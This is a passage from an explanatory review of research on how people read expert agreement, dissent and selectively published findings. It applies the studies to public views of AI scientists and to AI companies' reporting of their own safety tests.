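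Participants who came to think less of the skill of the scientists in the majority at a given step were also more likely to lower their belief at that step. Changes in the skill and bias ratings explained only 12% of the variation in how people updated their beliefs, and a model based on demographics, politics and trust in academic scientists explained only 7%.

Orchinik and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of agreement on belief passes through people's opinions of the scientists. They estimated 45% in the main control group and 40% in a second sample of 521 people, but only 9% in a third sample of 1,446, the only preregistered one. Perceived skill mattered most in all three. These estimates have the same weakness as the later steps of the gateway belief model, because the researchers set the level of agreement but not what people thought of the scientists. It seems fairly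 safe to say that people draw conclusions about scientists from how much they agree, but it is still unclear how much this contributes to the effect of a consensus message.

The remaining participants read an extra paragraph before answering. One version, on the long history of climate science, raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points at any given level of agreement, and ratings of the majority's skill by about 2. The other version explained how scientific institutions keep bias in check, but it had little effect on perceived bias. It may have raised the skill ratings slightly. If this result carries over to AI, it is discouraging, because many of the doubts about AI experts concern their motives. Someone who thinks that warnings about AI are marketing may not change their mind after reading a paragraph about peer review.

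### Why unanimity can lower confidence

Distrusting perfect agreement can be rational. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, showed this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using a police line-up as their main example. In experiments with simulated crimes, witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present, and would have picked an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues then supposed that 1% of line-ups are flawed in a way that leads nine witnesses in ten to choose the suspect, guilty or not, for instance because only he fits the description. Under that assumption, confidence in his guilt peaks below 95% at three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 goes wrong this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

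The same reasoning applies to experts. Suppose an observer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Experts judge it independently, and each is right 80% of the time. But there is a 5% chance that the field is *captured*, meaning here that every expert affirms the claim whether or not it is true.

If there were 20,000 such fields with ten experts each, half with a true claim and half with a false one, 500 fields in each half would be captured, and all ten experts in them would affirm the claim. In the other 9,500 fields with a true claim, all ten experts would be right in about 11% of cases, which adds some 1,020 unanimous fields. The other 9,500 fields with a false claim would add almost none, because ten independent experts almost never all make the same mistake. All ten experts would therefore affirm the claim in about 2,020 fields, and the claim would be true in 1,520 of them,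 so an observer who sees ten experts agree should be 75% confident that they are right.

In general, after *n* experts have affirmed the claim and none has rejected it, the observer's confidence is

(0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.10).

| Experts who affirm, with none against | Confidence if capture is impossible | Confidence with a 5% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
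| 3 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 55% |

As more experts agree, the terms with powers in them shrink towards zero, leaving 0.05 ÷ 0.10, which is the 50% the observer started with. The observer becomes increasingly sure that the experts' answers contain no information, but never comes to see the claim as more likely to be false than true.

If nine experts affirm the claim and one rejects it, confidence rises to over 99.9%. Ten independent experts split nine to one in favour of a true claim about 27% of the time, and in favour of a false one about four times in a million. A captured field never splits, so one dissenter shows that the other nine were free to disagree.

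In *When Consensus Acquits*, political scientist Torun Dewan makes this argument about courts, writing that the lone dissenter "authenticates" the case against the accused. Both Dewan and Gunn and colleagues apply the argument to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which by law freed a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. Maimonides, who codified that law in the Middle Ages, justified the rule without probability theory, on the grounds that a capital court must include someone who argues for the defence. *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, a philosophical paper on science, reaches a similar view. It argues that a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when it includes a minority that others have to take seriously.

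### What if a captured field has dissenters?

The 99.9% figure holds only if a captured field never has a dissenter, and real fields under pressure usually have a few. If each expert in a captured field has a 5% chance of dissenting, regardless of the truth, confidence is about 94% after a nine-to-one split and about 82% after a unanimous ten. A dissenter still raises confidence in this case, but by much less than under the original assumption.

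Unanimity can also be more convincing than a nine-to-one split. If a captured field always has exactly one dissenter, perhaps because whoever controls it knows that unanimity can look suspicious, confidence after a nine-to-one split drops to 86%. Unanimity is then nearly conclusive, because only a free field could produce it. The split and unanimity are equally convincing when a captured field has one dissenter about five times in seven and none otherwise.

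That threshold comes from a general result that the philosopher Finnur Dellsén proved in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, which compares two ratios. The first is how many times more often independent experts reach near-consensus than unanimity when the claim is true (2.5 in the example above). The second is the same ratio for experts who merely follow the majority. As long as independent experts hardly ever agree on a falsehood, near-consensus is better evidence than unanimity whenever the first ratio is larger.

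Dellsén gives an example with 100 experts, at least 51 of whom accept a theory, and a 1% chance that nearly all the others copied the majority. The agreement supports the theory most when about 95 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86. Dellsén also tried a version in which copying is more likely to leave a few dissenters than none, and acceptance by 95 still supported the theory more than acceptance by all 100.

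The worry about copying has a historical precedent. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, and several other French physicists then reported seeing it too, although it did not exist. Dellsén also points to psychological experiments on conformity, in which people give in to a majority most readily when it is unanimous and much less once anybody disagrees. A visible dissenter may therefore help keep the rest of a group honest and also be a sign that they are honest.

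Dewan answers the problem of staged dissent by arguing that dissent is harder to stage than agreement. Whoever controls a court can order everyone to convict, but arranging a believable holdout takes extra effort. This may be true of show trials, but Dewan accepts that a government can also capture a court by packing it with a loyal majority and letting the minority write all the dissents it likes, as in Poland after 2015. The vote count then looks ordinary, so observers cannot use it to detect the capture.

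Both kinds are possible in AI. Contracts that forbid criticism could make a company's staff look unanimous when they are not. If companies influenced the field through hiring and research grants, it would be more like the packed court, with a comfortable majority and a few well-known critics. The existence of those critics would not show that the majority was independent. In surveys, AI researchers are far from unanimous about the chance of catastrophe, so the argument against unanimous agreement applies more to particular groups, such as the signatories of a company statement, than to the field as a whole.

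The result also depends on the assumption that captured experts ignore the truth completely. Gunn and colleagues note that if captured experts' answers still carry some information, confidence falls for a while and then recovers as more experts agree. For example, if captured experts affirm true claims 95% of the time and false ones 90% of the time, the observer's confidence in a unanimous verdict is 93% with four experts, about 82% with twenty-two, and 94% with fifty.

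### Experts who share their evidence

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, did not believe the line-up result. In his blog post *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, he suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence and pointed out that the paper had no data on actual police line-ups. He found the mathematics interesting but was disturbed that people so readily applied it to real situations.

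His complaint about data is fair. Gunn and colleagues took the witnesses' error rates from experiments, but they chose the 1% failure rate themselves, and the result depends on it. They also concede that the judges of the Sanhedrin talked to one another, so their votes were not independent and the exact curves are probably wrong.

Gelman's post doesn't explain how independence would change the answer, but some of his readers did. If the culprit had a striking feature, such as blond hair, every witness might notice it and choose the same man without anyone doing anything wrong. Unanimity would then be normal in an honest line-up, so it could not be a sign of rigging. Whether the witnesses were right would depend on how many other people in the line-up were blond.

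Experts are more like these witnesses than like the independent judges in the worked example, because they read the same papers and learn from the same data. In the extreme case, uncaptured experts all reason from identical evidence and always reach the same conclusion, which is right 80% of the time. An observer should then be 77% confident in the claim whether one expert affirms it or a hundred do.

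The independence assumption also gives absurd results when experts disagree. If a hundred independent experts, each right 80% of the time, split sixty to forty, the odds in favour of the majority would be about a trillion to one. A 60% majority doesn't justify that much confidence. AI researchers who disagree about the chance of catastrophe are clearly not making small, independent errors on a question that most of them get right.

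Unanimity is also less suspicious when the question is easy. If experts are right 98% of the time and twenty affirm a claim while none dissent, the observer can be 93% confident, compared with 55% in the original example. Dellsén therefore exempts matters on which experts could hardly be wrong by now, such as the roundness of the Earth or the cause of tuberculosis. Observers must then know roughly how hard a question is before they can tell whether agreement on it is reassuring. They can at least be confident that predictions about future AI systems are hard.

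### Counting the same voice twice

The unanimity argument concerns people who trust agreement more than they should. Laboratory evidence suggests that many people don't notice even obvious signs that sources are repeating one another. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly University of Bonn students, to estimate an unknown number from four computer-generated clues. In one round the clues were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75.

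Half the participants saw those four numbers. The others saw the first number unchanged and the average of the first with each of the other three: 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew exactly how the computers had produced the numbers and had to pass a test on it before starting. They could have recovered the original numbers with a little arithmetic and reached 7.75 as well. Their median estimate was 9.1, compared with 8 in the other group, because many of them averaged the numbers they saw and so counted the 12 several times. The two groups differed significantly in nine out of ten rounds.

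Most people either corrected for the repetition almost fully or hardly at all. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the task but did not reduce the error. The error disappeared when Enke and Zimmermann simplified the problem to two underlying clues and two messages, and came back when they added more messages without making the arithmetic harder. It also shrank when participants alternated between overlapping and independent clues, which drew their attention to the difference. So most people can do the calculation but don't realise they need to.

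The clues were numbers from computers, but a further experiment used real newspaper reports of economic forecasts. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, so the two forecasts came partly from the same people. Participants again tended to treat them as independent.

News about AI experts contains many overlaps of this kind. For example, Portfolio, Alexander and Hanania all cited AI Impacts' latest results. A reader who came across all three could think they had seen three separate pieces of evidence when they had seen the results of one survey. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make this mistake with AI, but news coverage is more complicated than the Bonn laboratory setting, and articles rarely show who got which information from whom.

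People may trust agreement too much because they count one source several times, or too little because they suspect the experts of acting together. Correcting one error won't necessarily correct the other. For example, a journalist who points out that five worried researchers all worked on the same team helps readers avoid counting one source five times, but also gives suspicious readers a reason to dismiss all five.

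### How Americans rate AI scientists

How people interpret agreement among AI scientists should depend on what they already think of those scientists. The best evidence on those opinions comes from surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how US adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 items, each scored from 1 to 5. The surveys on AI had 1,555 respondents in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025.

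AI scientists scored lowest overall in both years. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to one aspect of prudence, the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. AI scientists got their worst score on that item, 2.33 in 2025. The table gives some of the scores, and higher numbers are always more favourable.

| | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
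| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Prudence explains only part of the difference in how Americans see AI scientists and scientists in general. In 2025, the widest gap between the two groups was on trustworthiness (0.59 points), followed by personal benefit (0.54), then values and unintended consequences (both 0.52). The gap on competence was 0.26. Americans seem to think AI scientists are competent but may not be working for the public's benefit.

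Orchinik and colleagues found that consensus messages worked best on people who took agreement as a sign of skill. Respondents to the Annenberg surveys rated AI scientists fairly well for skill, but those who doubt the scientists' honesty could attribute agreement to dishonesty instead, which might make a consensus message less effective. No study has tested this directly. The Annenberg surveys did not ask what people would conclude if AI scientists agreed, and respondents may have had quite different people in mind, from university researchers to the heads of AI companies.

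Attitudes to AI scientists were not very partisan. On the overall scale, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Political ideology explained about 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists and 31% for climate scientists. Party loyalty was therefore probably not why some Americans distrusted AI scientists in early 2025, which may make their distrust easier to change. Ratings hardly moved between the two years while more people took up AI tools, so familiarity had not changed that distrust so far.

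### Who the dissenter is

Most reports of expert disagreement name at least one dissenter, so readers can ask whether that person knows the subject and what they stand to gain. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these two factors matter in three experiments at the University of Adelaide. The participants were 105 psychology students, 110 people recruited online from 22 countries, and 105 Australians recruited online.

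Every participant read 16 short news articles, invented but based on real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*. In each, a scientist made a claim in their own field, such as that moonlit nights lead a bird called the northern black swift to fly higher. Another professor then called the findings debatable. The researchers varied whether the second professor worked in the relevant field and whether they had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills or a rival theory to defend. Participants rated the first scientist's trustworthiness and their own belief in the claim from 0 to 10.

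In all three experiments, people believed the claim less when the dissenter was an expert in the field than when they were not. The difference was 0.65 points among the students, 0.30 in the international sample and 0.46 among the Australians. Trust in the scientist who made the claim was also lower, by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The students believed the claim 0.39 points more when the dissenter had a vested interest. In the other two groups, a vested interest made no reliable overall difference to belief in the claim or trust in the scientist who made it.

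The third experiment also measured trust in the dissenter. The Australians trusted dissenters less if they had a vested interest (3.96 against 4.95), but this didn't restore their belief in the claim. Some may have missed the vested interest, because they identified whether there was a conflict of interest in only about 12 of the 16 articles, compared with 14 for expertise. Others seem to have noticed it and trusted the dissenter less, but still doubted the claim.

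Every article in the study by van Antwerpen and colleagues contained a dissenter, so they could measure how much belief depended on who disagreed, but not how much the disagreement itself reduced belief. They also deliberately chose neutral claims, on subjects such as the northern black swift, about which few people have strong feelings. Many people have already made up their minds about AI companies, however, and may pay more attention to who employs a speaker.

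If the results do carry over, disclosing an AI expert's employer would protect readers less than one might hope. Someone who hears a company scientist call the risks exaggerated might trust that scientist less and still come away less worried. Expertise would be the stronger cue, but it is hard to judge in AI. Most readers would consider a machine learning professor who has never studied safety an expert in the relevant field, but many safety researchers would disagree.

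## What people infer from findings that are not published

A company that tests its own AI models for safety sees the results first and can choose which ones to publish. *Selective disclosure* means publishing some true findings and withholding others according to what they show. It misleads people who treat the findings they see as a fair sample of all the findings, a tendency called *selection neglect*. In the early 1980s economists argued that hiding bad results shouldn't work, because readers would notice that results were missing and assume the worst. In laboratory experiments since then, many people have not assumed the worst. Those experiments used number-guessing games, and nobody seems to have repeated them with findings about AI.

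### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose a company tests a model and gets a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. It can publish the grade or say nothing, but it can't lie. If companies never published, readers would expect the average grade, 3, so a company with a 5 would gain by publishing. Once readers expect every 5 to be published, silence means a 4 or lower, with an average of 2.5, so a company with a 4 gains by publishing too. Silence then means a 3 or lower, with an average of 2, so companies with a 3 publish, and companies with a 2 follow for the same reason. Only a company with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, so readers are right to treat silence as the worst grade.

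Economists call this process *unraveling*. It needn't take any time, because the company and its readers can each work through the steps before any results exist.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that unraveling happens even without competition to encourage good sellers to stand out, when a single seller will never meet the buyer again. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside and may make any true statement about the number. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six.

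In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. In his model, if the buyer has time for only a few of them, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a company ran forty safety tests and its report had room for ten, readers should assume that the other thirty went no better than the worst of the ten, which would keep them from being misled even though they wouldn't learn the thirty results.

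### Where safety tests depart from the theory

Unraveling requires that readers know the company has the finding, that the company can easily publish it, that readers can check what it publishes, and that they are suspicious when it publishes nothing. For tests inside an AI company, the first three conditions are only partly met.

When a company releases a model, readers can assume that it ran some safety tests, but they may not know which ones or how many. They may not know about any tests on models it never released. Milgrom's result holds only if buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is very hard to do from outside the company.

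*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, an economics paper, describes what happens when a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. Suppose half of all AI models are safe and a test gives a clear answer half the time. Out of 100 models, 25 clearly pass, 25 clearly fail and 50 get no clear result. If companies publish only the passes, 75 models have no published result. Of those, 25 are safe, so a perfectly rational reader would give each one a one-in-three chance of being safe. Companies whose models failed benefit from staying silent, because even a suspicious reader cannot tell their models from those with inconclusive results.

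A company may also not publish a result because writing it up takes staff time or because some details could help attackers or competitors. These reasons are legitimate, so readers can't assume that every unpublished result is bad, but a company can also use them as an excuse.

Checking a claim is even harder. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify after the sale, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Our model is safe" is similarly vague. "The model refused 96 of these 100 requests" is easier to verify, but only if outsiders have access to the same model and requests.

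The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good. A test showing that a model can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks may alarm a regulator and impress an investor. If readers don't know which audience the company cares about more, they can't tell what its silence means.

The conditions come closest to holding for a standard test that outsiders can run and that all of a company's competitors report. Readers can then easily notice a missing score, and they have good reason to suspect that it was poor. The conditions hold least well for one-off internal studies, which may produce the most surprising findings.

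### What people guess when they hear nothing

Businesses often stay silent even where conditions seem to favour disclosure. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and that universities tend to publicise only the rankings in which they do well. This silence could have many causes, so the economists built a game that met all the theory's conditions except possibly the one that readers are suspicious of silence.

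In a Harvard laboratory experiment, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played a game over 45 rounds. In each round, a computer anonymously paired a sender with a receiver and gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or skip, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher. Both players knew these rules, and knew that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen to skip.

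Some participants kept the same role throughout, and others switched roles at random. In one of the groups that switched, participants learned the secret number after every round, even if the sender had hidden it.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
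| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a blank screen | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a blank screen | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average number behind a blank screen, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after a blank screen, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

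Unraveling began as the theory predicts, with senders disclosing nearly all the 4s and 5s, but it stalled at 2. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when a sender disclosed nothing. Someone who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, so these receivers made about 60% of the adjustment they should have made.

Senders, by contrast, predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and many people who looked naive as receivers played shrewdly as senders. Receivers' main mistake was to underestimate how often senders reported middling numbers. In the groups without feedback, they thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% or 43% had. They therefore overestimated how often an unreported number was a 2 or a 3.

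Senders gained little by hiding a 2. In the fixed-role group, receivers guessed 2.24 on average after a blank screen and 2.20 after a reported 2, even though they could see that the number was 2. Jin and colleagues suspect that receivers felt they owed something to senders who had honestly reported a low number. If readers of company reports feel the same way, admitting a modest problem might hurt a company less than the theory implies.

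Multiplying the stakes by ten did not reduce receivers' losses. Feedback after every round helped, but slowly. Receivers with feedback still guessed 0.29 too high in the middle 15 rounds, and the error almost disappeared only in the last 15. Towards the end of the session, the researchers told the participants who switched roles how often senders had reported each number, but this general information did not lower guesses after a blank screen. In an early account of the project for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers had recommended this kind of summary as a realistic way to educate consumers, but the later sessions did not support that recommendation.

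The Harvard participants learned by finding out repeatedly, soon after each silence, what had been withheld. Readers of AI news get almost no feedback of this kind about companies. An occasional leak months later is more like the summary, which did not help the participants learn.

### Averaging what is on the screen

The blank screen gave the Harvard receivers a reason to wonder, but a reader of a published report sees a page full of results and may not notice that any are missing. Enke (2020) studied this situation at the University of Bonn in *What You See Is All There Is*.

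A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had chosen, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it.

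In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, which made them 70 on average, so the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. A control group that saw the same four numbers plus two 70s estimated 110 on average, while the group that had to work out the hidden numbers estimated 119.

That was typical. Across all eight tasks, the average error was about half of what complete neglect would produce. But few people consistently made half the correction. Enke classified 224 participants from three versions of the experiment by the rule that best fitted their answers. He counted 150 as not even approximately rational, and 51 of those (23% of all participants) as ignoring the hidden numbers entirely. Many of the rest were inconsistent from task to task. Among the roughly half who were reasonably consistent, 87% either corrected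 fully or did not correct at all.

People might ignore hidden numbers because they can't work out how to correct for them, or because they never think of them. Enke ran further versions to find out which:

- The computer chose the visible numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct. Participants only had to remember that each hidden number was worth 100 on average. As many people as before simply averaged what they could see.
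- Any hidden number had to be 70, but the visible numbers were either awkward (such as 104, 114 and 148) or all 130. The correction was equally easy in both cases, yet people neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were awkward.
- A hint on the screen told participants to pay attention to the numbers they were not seeing. This cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely.

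All three results suggest that many people don't think of the hidden numbers. When Enke asked directly what numbers above or below 100 would average, almost 80% answered correctly, so most could do the arithmetic. But the hint did not remove the error completely, so some participants probably found the correction difficult.

In another version, participants received the true answer after each of six practice tasks, but this made no difference. Jin and colleagues' participants did learn from feedback, but they played up to 45 rounds of a simpler game.

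If these results carry over, a long technical report may make readers less likely to ask what it leaves out, because understanding the contents takes all their attention. A line giving the number of tests the company ran but did not report could then be more useful than its length suggests.

### Working back from a filtered record

Selective disclosure can greatly distort a record even when every published result is genuine. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests and six of them (30%) find a problem. If the company publishes 90% of the clean results and 30% of the problems, it will publish, on average, 12.6 of the 14 clean results and 1.8 of the six problems. Problems would then make up 1.8 of the 14.4 published results, or 12.5%.

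A reader who knows both publication rates can correct for this by dividing each published number by its rate. This gives 1.8 ÷ 0.3 = 6 problems and 12.6 ÷ 0.9 = 14 clean results, so problems are again 30% of the total. The reader can also find this share from the ratio of the two rates alone. Clean results are three times as likely to be published, so the reader multiplies the published odds of a problem, 1 to 7, by three and gets 3 to 7.

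The correction is only as accurate as the reader's estimate of the publication rates. A reader who thought the company published 60% of its problems would correct 12.5% only to about 18%. Chance also matters when there are so few tests. If each of the six problems has an independent 30% chance of publication, there is a 12% chance that none is published, in which case the corrected estimate would still be zero.

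Knowing that there were twenty tests also helps. If the company publishes two problems and thirteen clean results, five are missing, so the true rate of problems must be between 10% (if all five were clean) and 35% (if all five found problems). A reader following Grossman and Milgrom would assume 35%, which in this case is much closer to the truth than the published 13%.

People can make this sort of correction when someone tells them exactly how the filter works. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, each equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one but only one in ten of the blue ones. Participants guessed the share of red balls in the urn.

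The 62 people who knew this rule guessed the reddest urn 31% of the time, close to the correct third. Another 62 people, who knew only that some draws were hidden, guessed it 53% of the time, and a third group of 62, who heard nothing about hidden draws, guessed it 57% of the time. Telling people that some draws were hidden therefore made little difference unless they also knew the rule. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence grew over the rounds, even though many people were seeing almost only red balls from an urn that could be at most 60% red.

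Enke's participants also knew the rule, and many still ignored the hidden numbers. The urn task may have been easier because it offered three possible answers and didn't require participants to calculate an average. Either way, a general caution that companies don't publish everything is unlikely to be enough. A company's publication rates would help far more, but outsiders rarely have them.

So far the filter has hidden problems, but it can also exaggerate them, because alarming results may spread further than clean ones. Suppose the company publishes all twenty results, but 90% of the problems reach a typical reader and only 30% of the clean results do. That reader sees 5.4 of the 6 problems and 4.2 of the 14 clean results, and concludes that 56% of tests find a problem.

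| What filters the twenty results | Problems the reader sees | Clean results the reader sees | Apparent rate of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| The company, which favours clean results | 1.8 | 12.6 | 12.5% |
| News coverage, which favours problems | 5.4 | 4.2 | 56% |
| Both, one after the other | 1.62 | 3.78 | 30% |

With these numbers, the two filters happen to cancel out, so the reader sees the true rate. A reader who corrects for the company's filter but not the news filter would estimate 56%, which is less accurate than taking the coverage at face value. People who distrust only companies, or only journalists, are therefore not necessarily better informed than people who distrust neither. Anyone can measure the news filter by comparing coverage with published reports, but only insiders can measure the company's filter, because they would have to compare published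 reports with everything the company found.

### A propagandist who never lies

A company can filter research it doesn't control. In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking, much of it independent. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model to test whether such a strategy could work using only real results.

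The model has two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, working for example 55% of the time, but nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who lean towards B try it on some patients, say ten, and those who lean towards A learn nothing new.
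2. Scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
3. Policy makers, who do no research, start out sceptical of B. They hear from a certain number of scientists and update in the same way.
4. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results, picks out those in which B failed more often than it worked, and passes these on to every policy maker.
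5. The rounds repeat until the scientists agree.

In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Nobody in the model had done bad science or hidden a result from other scientists.

The arithmetic of a single round shows how this happens. Suppose twenty scientists each test B on ten patients. In Bayes' rule, the weight of a result depends on how many more successes than failures it contains. With a success rate of 55%, an average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, which counts as +1. But about 26% of studies will by chance have more failures than successes, and these count as −3 on average. The propagandist can expect about five of them each round, totalling roughly −16. A policy maker who listens to ten scientists gets +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist, so each round pushes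 the policy maker further towards the wrong answer.

Consulting more scientists helps because it raises the positive number without changing the negative one. In this example, a policy maker would have to consult at least sixteen of the twenty scientists to move towards the truth. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policy makers with more connections to scientists were also consistently harder to deceive.

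The propagandist is powerful partly because policy makers may hear the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist and count it twice. If they noticed the repeats, listening to nine scientists would be enough in this example. When Weatherall and colleagues removed double counting from the model, the propagandist became weaker but the overall pattern remained.

Larger studies also protect policy makers, because fewer of them give misleading results. At a 55% success rate, about 13% of studies with 100 patients would have more failures than successes, compared with less than 0.1% of studies with 1,000 patients. The propagandist also has fewer misleading results to use if B is much better than A.

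A larger research community can make it easier for a propagandist to mislead policy makers. If the field grows from twenty scientists to fifty and policy makers still listen to ten, they hear no more from the scientists, but the propagandist has two and a half times as many misleading results to choose from. A long debate often helps scientists reach the right answer, but it also gives a propagandist who is winning more time to mislead policy makers.

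In a second version, the propagandist pays for its own studies, publishes only the ones it likes, and does best by making each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed, making it look as though B never worked. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. Tests of AI models are easy to divide up in this way because someone who runs thousands of prompts can group them in many ways.

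Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy for a propagandist, since it costs little and the results don't carry a company's name. A campaigner, not just a company, could mislead people in the same way by sharing only genuine but alarming results about AI.

### A reporter who gives each side a turn

Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who does not want to mislead anyone and is the policy makers' only source of information. Each round, the journalist reports one randomly chosen result that favours A and one that favours B, reusing an old result if one side has no new one. The researchers compared this journalist with one who reports any two results at random and one who reports every result.

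Policy makers who relied on the "fair" journalist never ended up better informed than the others, and were often much worse informed by the time the scientists agreed. They still moved towards the truth, because results that favour the better treatment, B, tend to do so by a wider margin. With ten patients per study and a 55% success rate, the pro-B result counts as about +3.6 points and the pro-A result as −3.0, so policy makers gain roughly half a point per round. Two results chosen at random would give +2, so balanced reporting makes policy makers learn about a quarter as fast.

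This journalist does less damage than the propagandist, who can convince people of something false. The researchers also simulated a journalist who reported only surprising results. In some simulations this led policy makers to the wrong answer, but the outcome depended so much on the size of the studies that the researchers considered it ambiguous.

### What a simulation can and cannot show

In a simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, selectively sharing true results is enough to separate public belief from scientific opinion, without fraud or any pressure on scientists. Researchers can also run the same simulated history again without the propagandist, which historians can't do with the real history of tobacco. Weatherall and colleagues think their model is realistic enough to describe something that could really happen. They accept that the model alone can't establish that the strategy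 delayed action on smoking, but they think that the model and the historical record together give strong reason to believe it did.

Much of the model's result also follows from its assumption that policy makers show complete selection neglect. They apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result they see, but they never consider why the propagandist sends only bad news about B. If they reasoned like Milgrom's buyers, they would discount the propagandist's results, and the strategy would lose most of its effect. Enke's participants neglected about half of what they should have considered, and only 23% neglected all of it, so a real audience would probably be harder to fool than the simulated one.

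Another problem is that the model fits only some questions about AI. The simulated scientists can repeat their trials until the better treatment emerges, and the researchers left out the runs in which the scientists agreed on the wrong answer. Repeated tests can similarly show how often a particular AI system gives dangerous advice, but nobody can run repeated trials to measure the probability that future systems will cause a catastrophe.

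## How apparent consensus changes when dissenters fall silent or leave

Perceived consensus among experts can change when one of them withholds an opinion or leaves the group. A *dissenter* is an expert whose view differs from the prevailing view in their group, such as a worried engineer among optimists or an optimist at a safety institute. Most research on silent dissenters consists of mathematical models and surveys about politics. The survey respondents were ordinary citizens and employees, not AI researchers.

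### Keeping quiet and leaving

In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people keep track of which opinions are popular and say less when theirs seems unpopular. The Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* traces the idea to her research on the 1965 West German election. People were more willing to state an opinion when they thought it had more support.

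She called the process the *spiral of silence*. People fear isolation, so those who think they are in a minority stop speaking. Others then hear the opinion less often and think it is rarer than it is, which silences more of the people who hold it. Eventually only a "hard core" of people who don't mind being outnumbered still speaks.

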